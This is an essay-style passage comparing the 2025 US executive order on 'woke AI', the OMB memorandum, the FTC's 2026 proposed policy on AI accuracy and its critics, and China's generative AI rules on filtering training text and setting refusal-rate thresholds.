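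The 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the order also allows for technical limitations and makes exceptions for national security systems.

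The order's two principles match the distinction between truthfulness and neutrality, but the order also decides one case itself by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma". A supporter of those policies would call them a perspective, which a neutral model should describe as fairly as any other.

On 11 December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to carry out the order. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies that want federal contracts have to measure their models' political bias and disclose the results. The memorandum took effect in March 2026 and lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to the tracking service Digital Policy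 Alert.

Neither text specifies how developers should build a corpus. Both emphasise documentation, much as Ceron and colleagues do, and leave the remedy to the company. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for *Lawfare*, objects that companies can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a model's score depends so heavily on the test that a company could report whichever result it preferred.

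### The proposed rule on accuracy

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, proposed applying a related idea to the private market in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal (FTC announcement, 2026).

The commission argues that AI companies lead people to expect accurate answers that serve the user's purposes, and that a company violates this expectation if it secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal. Doing so may therefore be a deceptive practice, which federal law already prohibits. The commission's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices".

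According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal covers deliberate steering, not the errors that models make because the technology is imperfect. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, as long as the disclosure is prominent enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the legal theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company may sell a slanted chatbot if it is open about the slant. The proposal thus favours labelling the model rather than its sources.

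Both American texts focus on intention, so the rules could burden developers who try to correct a bias more than those who leave it alone. A developer who reweights the corpus to remove the left lean of ordinary web text has made a deliberate political judgement and may have to disclose it, while one who trains on the text as it is and passes on the lean hasn't deliberately encoded anything. Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus would be a clear case of deliberate steering, although he announced it publicly.

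The proposal also warns that complying with a state law such as Colorado's, which holds companies responsible for discriminatory results, does not excuse secretly altering a model's answers. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the commission treats any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. For example, if banks used to reject reliable borrowers from certain neighbourhoods, a lending model trained on their decisions can predict those decisions accurately and still be wrong about who would repay. Correcting the model would make it better at predicting repayment, which is what borrowers and banks care about.

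Other comments concern who gets to judge. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal would violate the constitutional protection of free speech by having the commission decide which answers are accurate enough. The International Center for Law & Economics wants substantial revisions, partly because the text gives few examples of what would break the law. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". The commission could reply that the constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, and that it would judge only whether a company kept its word. But to show that a company had secretly distorted an answer, the commission would often have to establish what the undistorted answer was.

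The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS reported in *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) that the commission had not said whether or when it would issue a final version.

### China's rules on training text

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The measures also require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state.

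A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set numerical limits to carry out these aims, and a national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer must examine each source before collecting text from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. By the formula for a filter's threshold, a 5 percent limit is right only if keeping one prohibited document does 19 times as much harm as losing a permitted one.

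The document also requires several sources for each language and each type of text, and a reasonable mixture of Chinese and foreign sources where developers use foreign ones. This is a form of inclusion, but only of sources that pass the filter. A corpus could meet the requirement with hundreds of newspapers, none of which opposes the government. Many of them would also repeat the same scripted articles, which Waight and colleagues found copied across ordinary Chinese websites.

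After post-training, a model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Developers must keep both sets of questions, and the second must include questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

These rules combine filtering, limited inclusion and correction after training. The government decides in advance which disagreements are legitimate. Harmful content includes material that most countries restrict, such as incitement to violence, but also political views that are ordinary elsewhere. An essay arguing that China should replace one-party rule with competitive elections could count as subversion, and a developer would then have to remove it even if all its factual claims were true.
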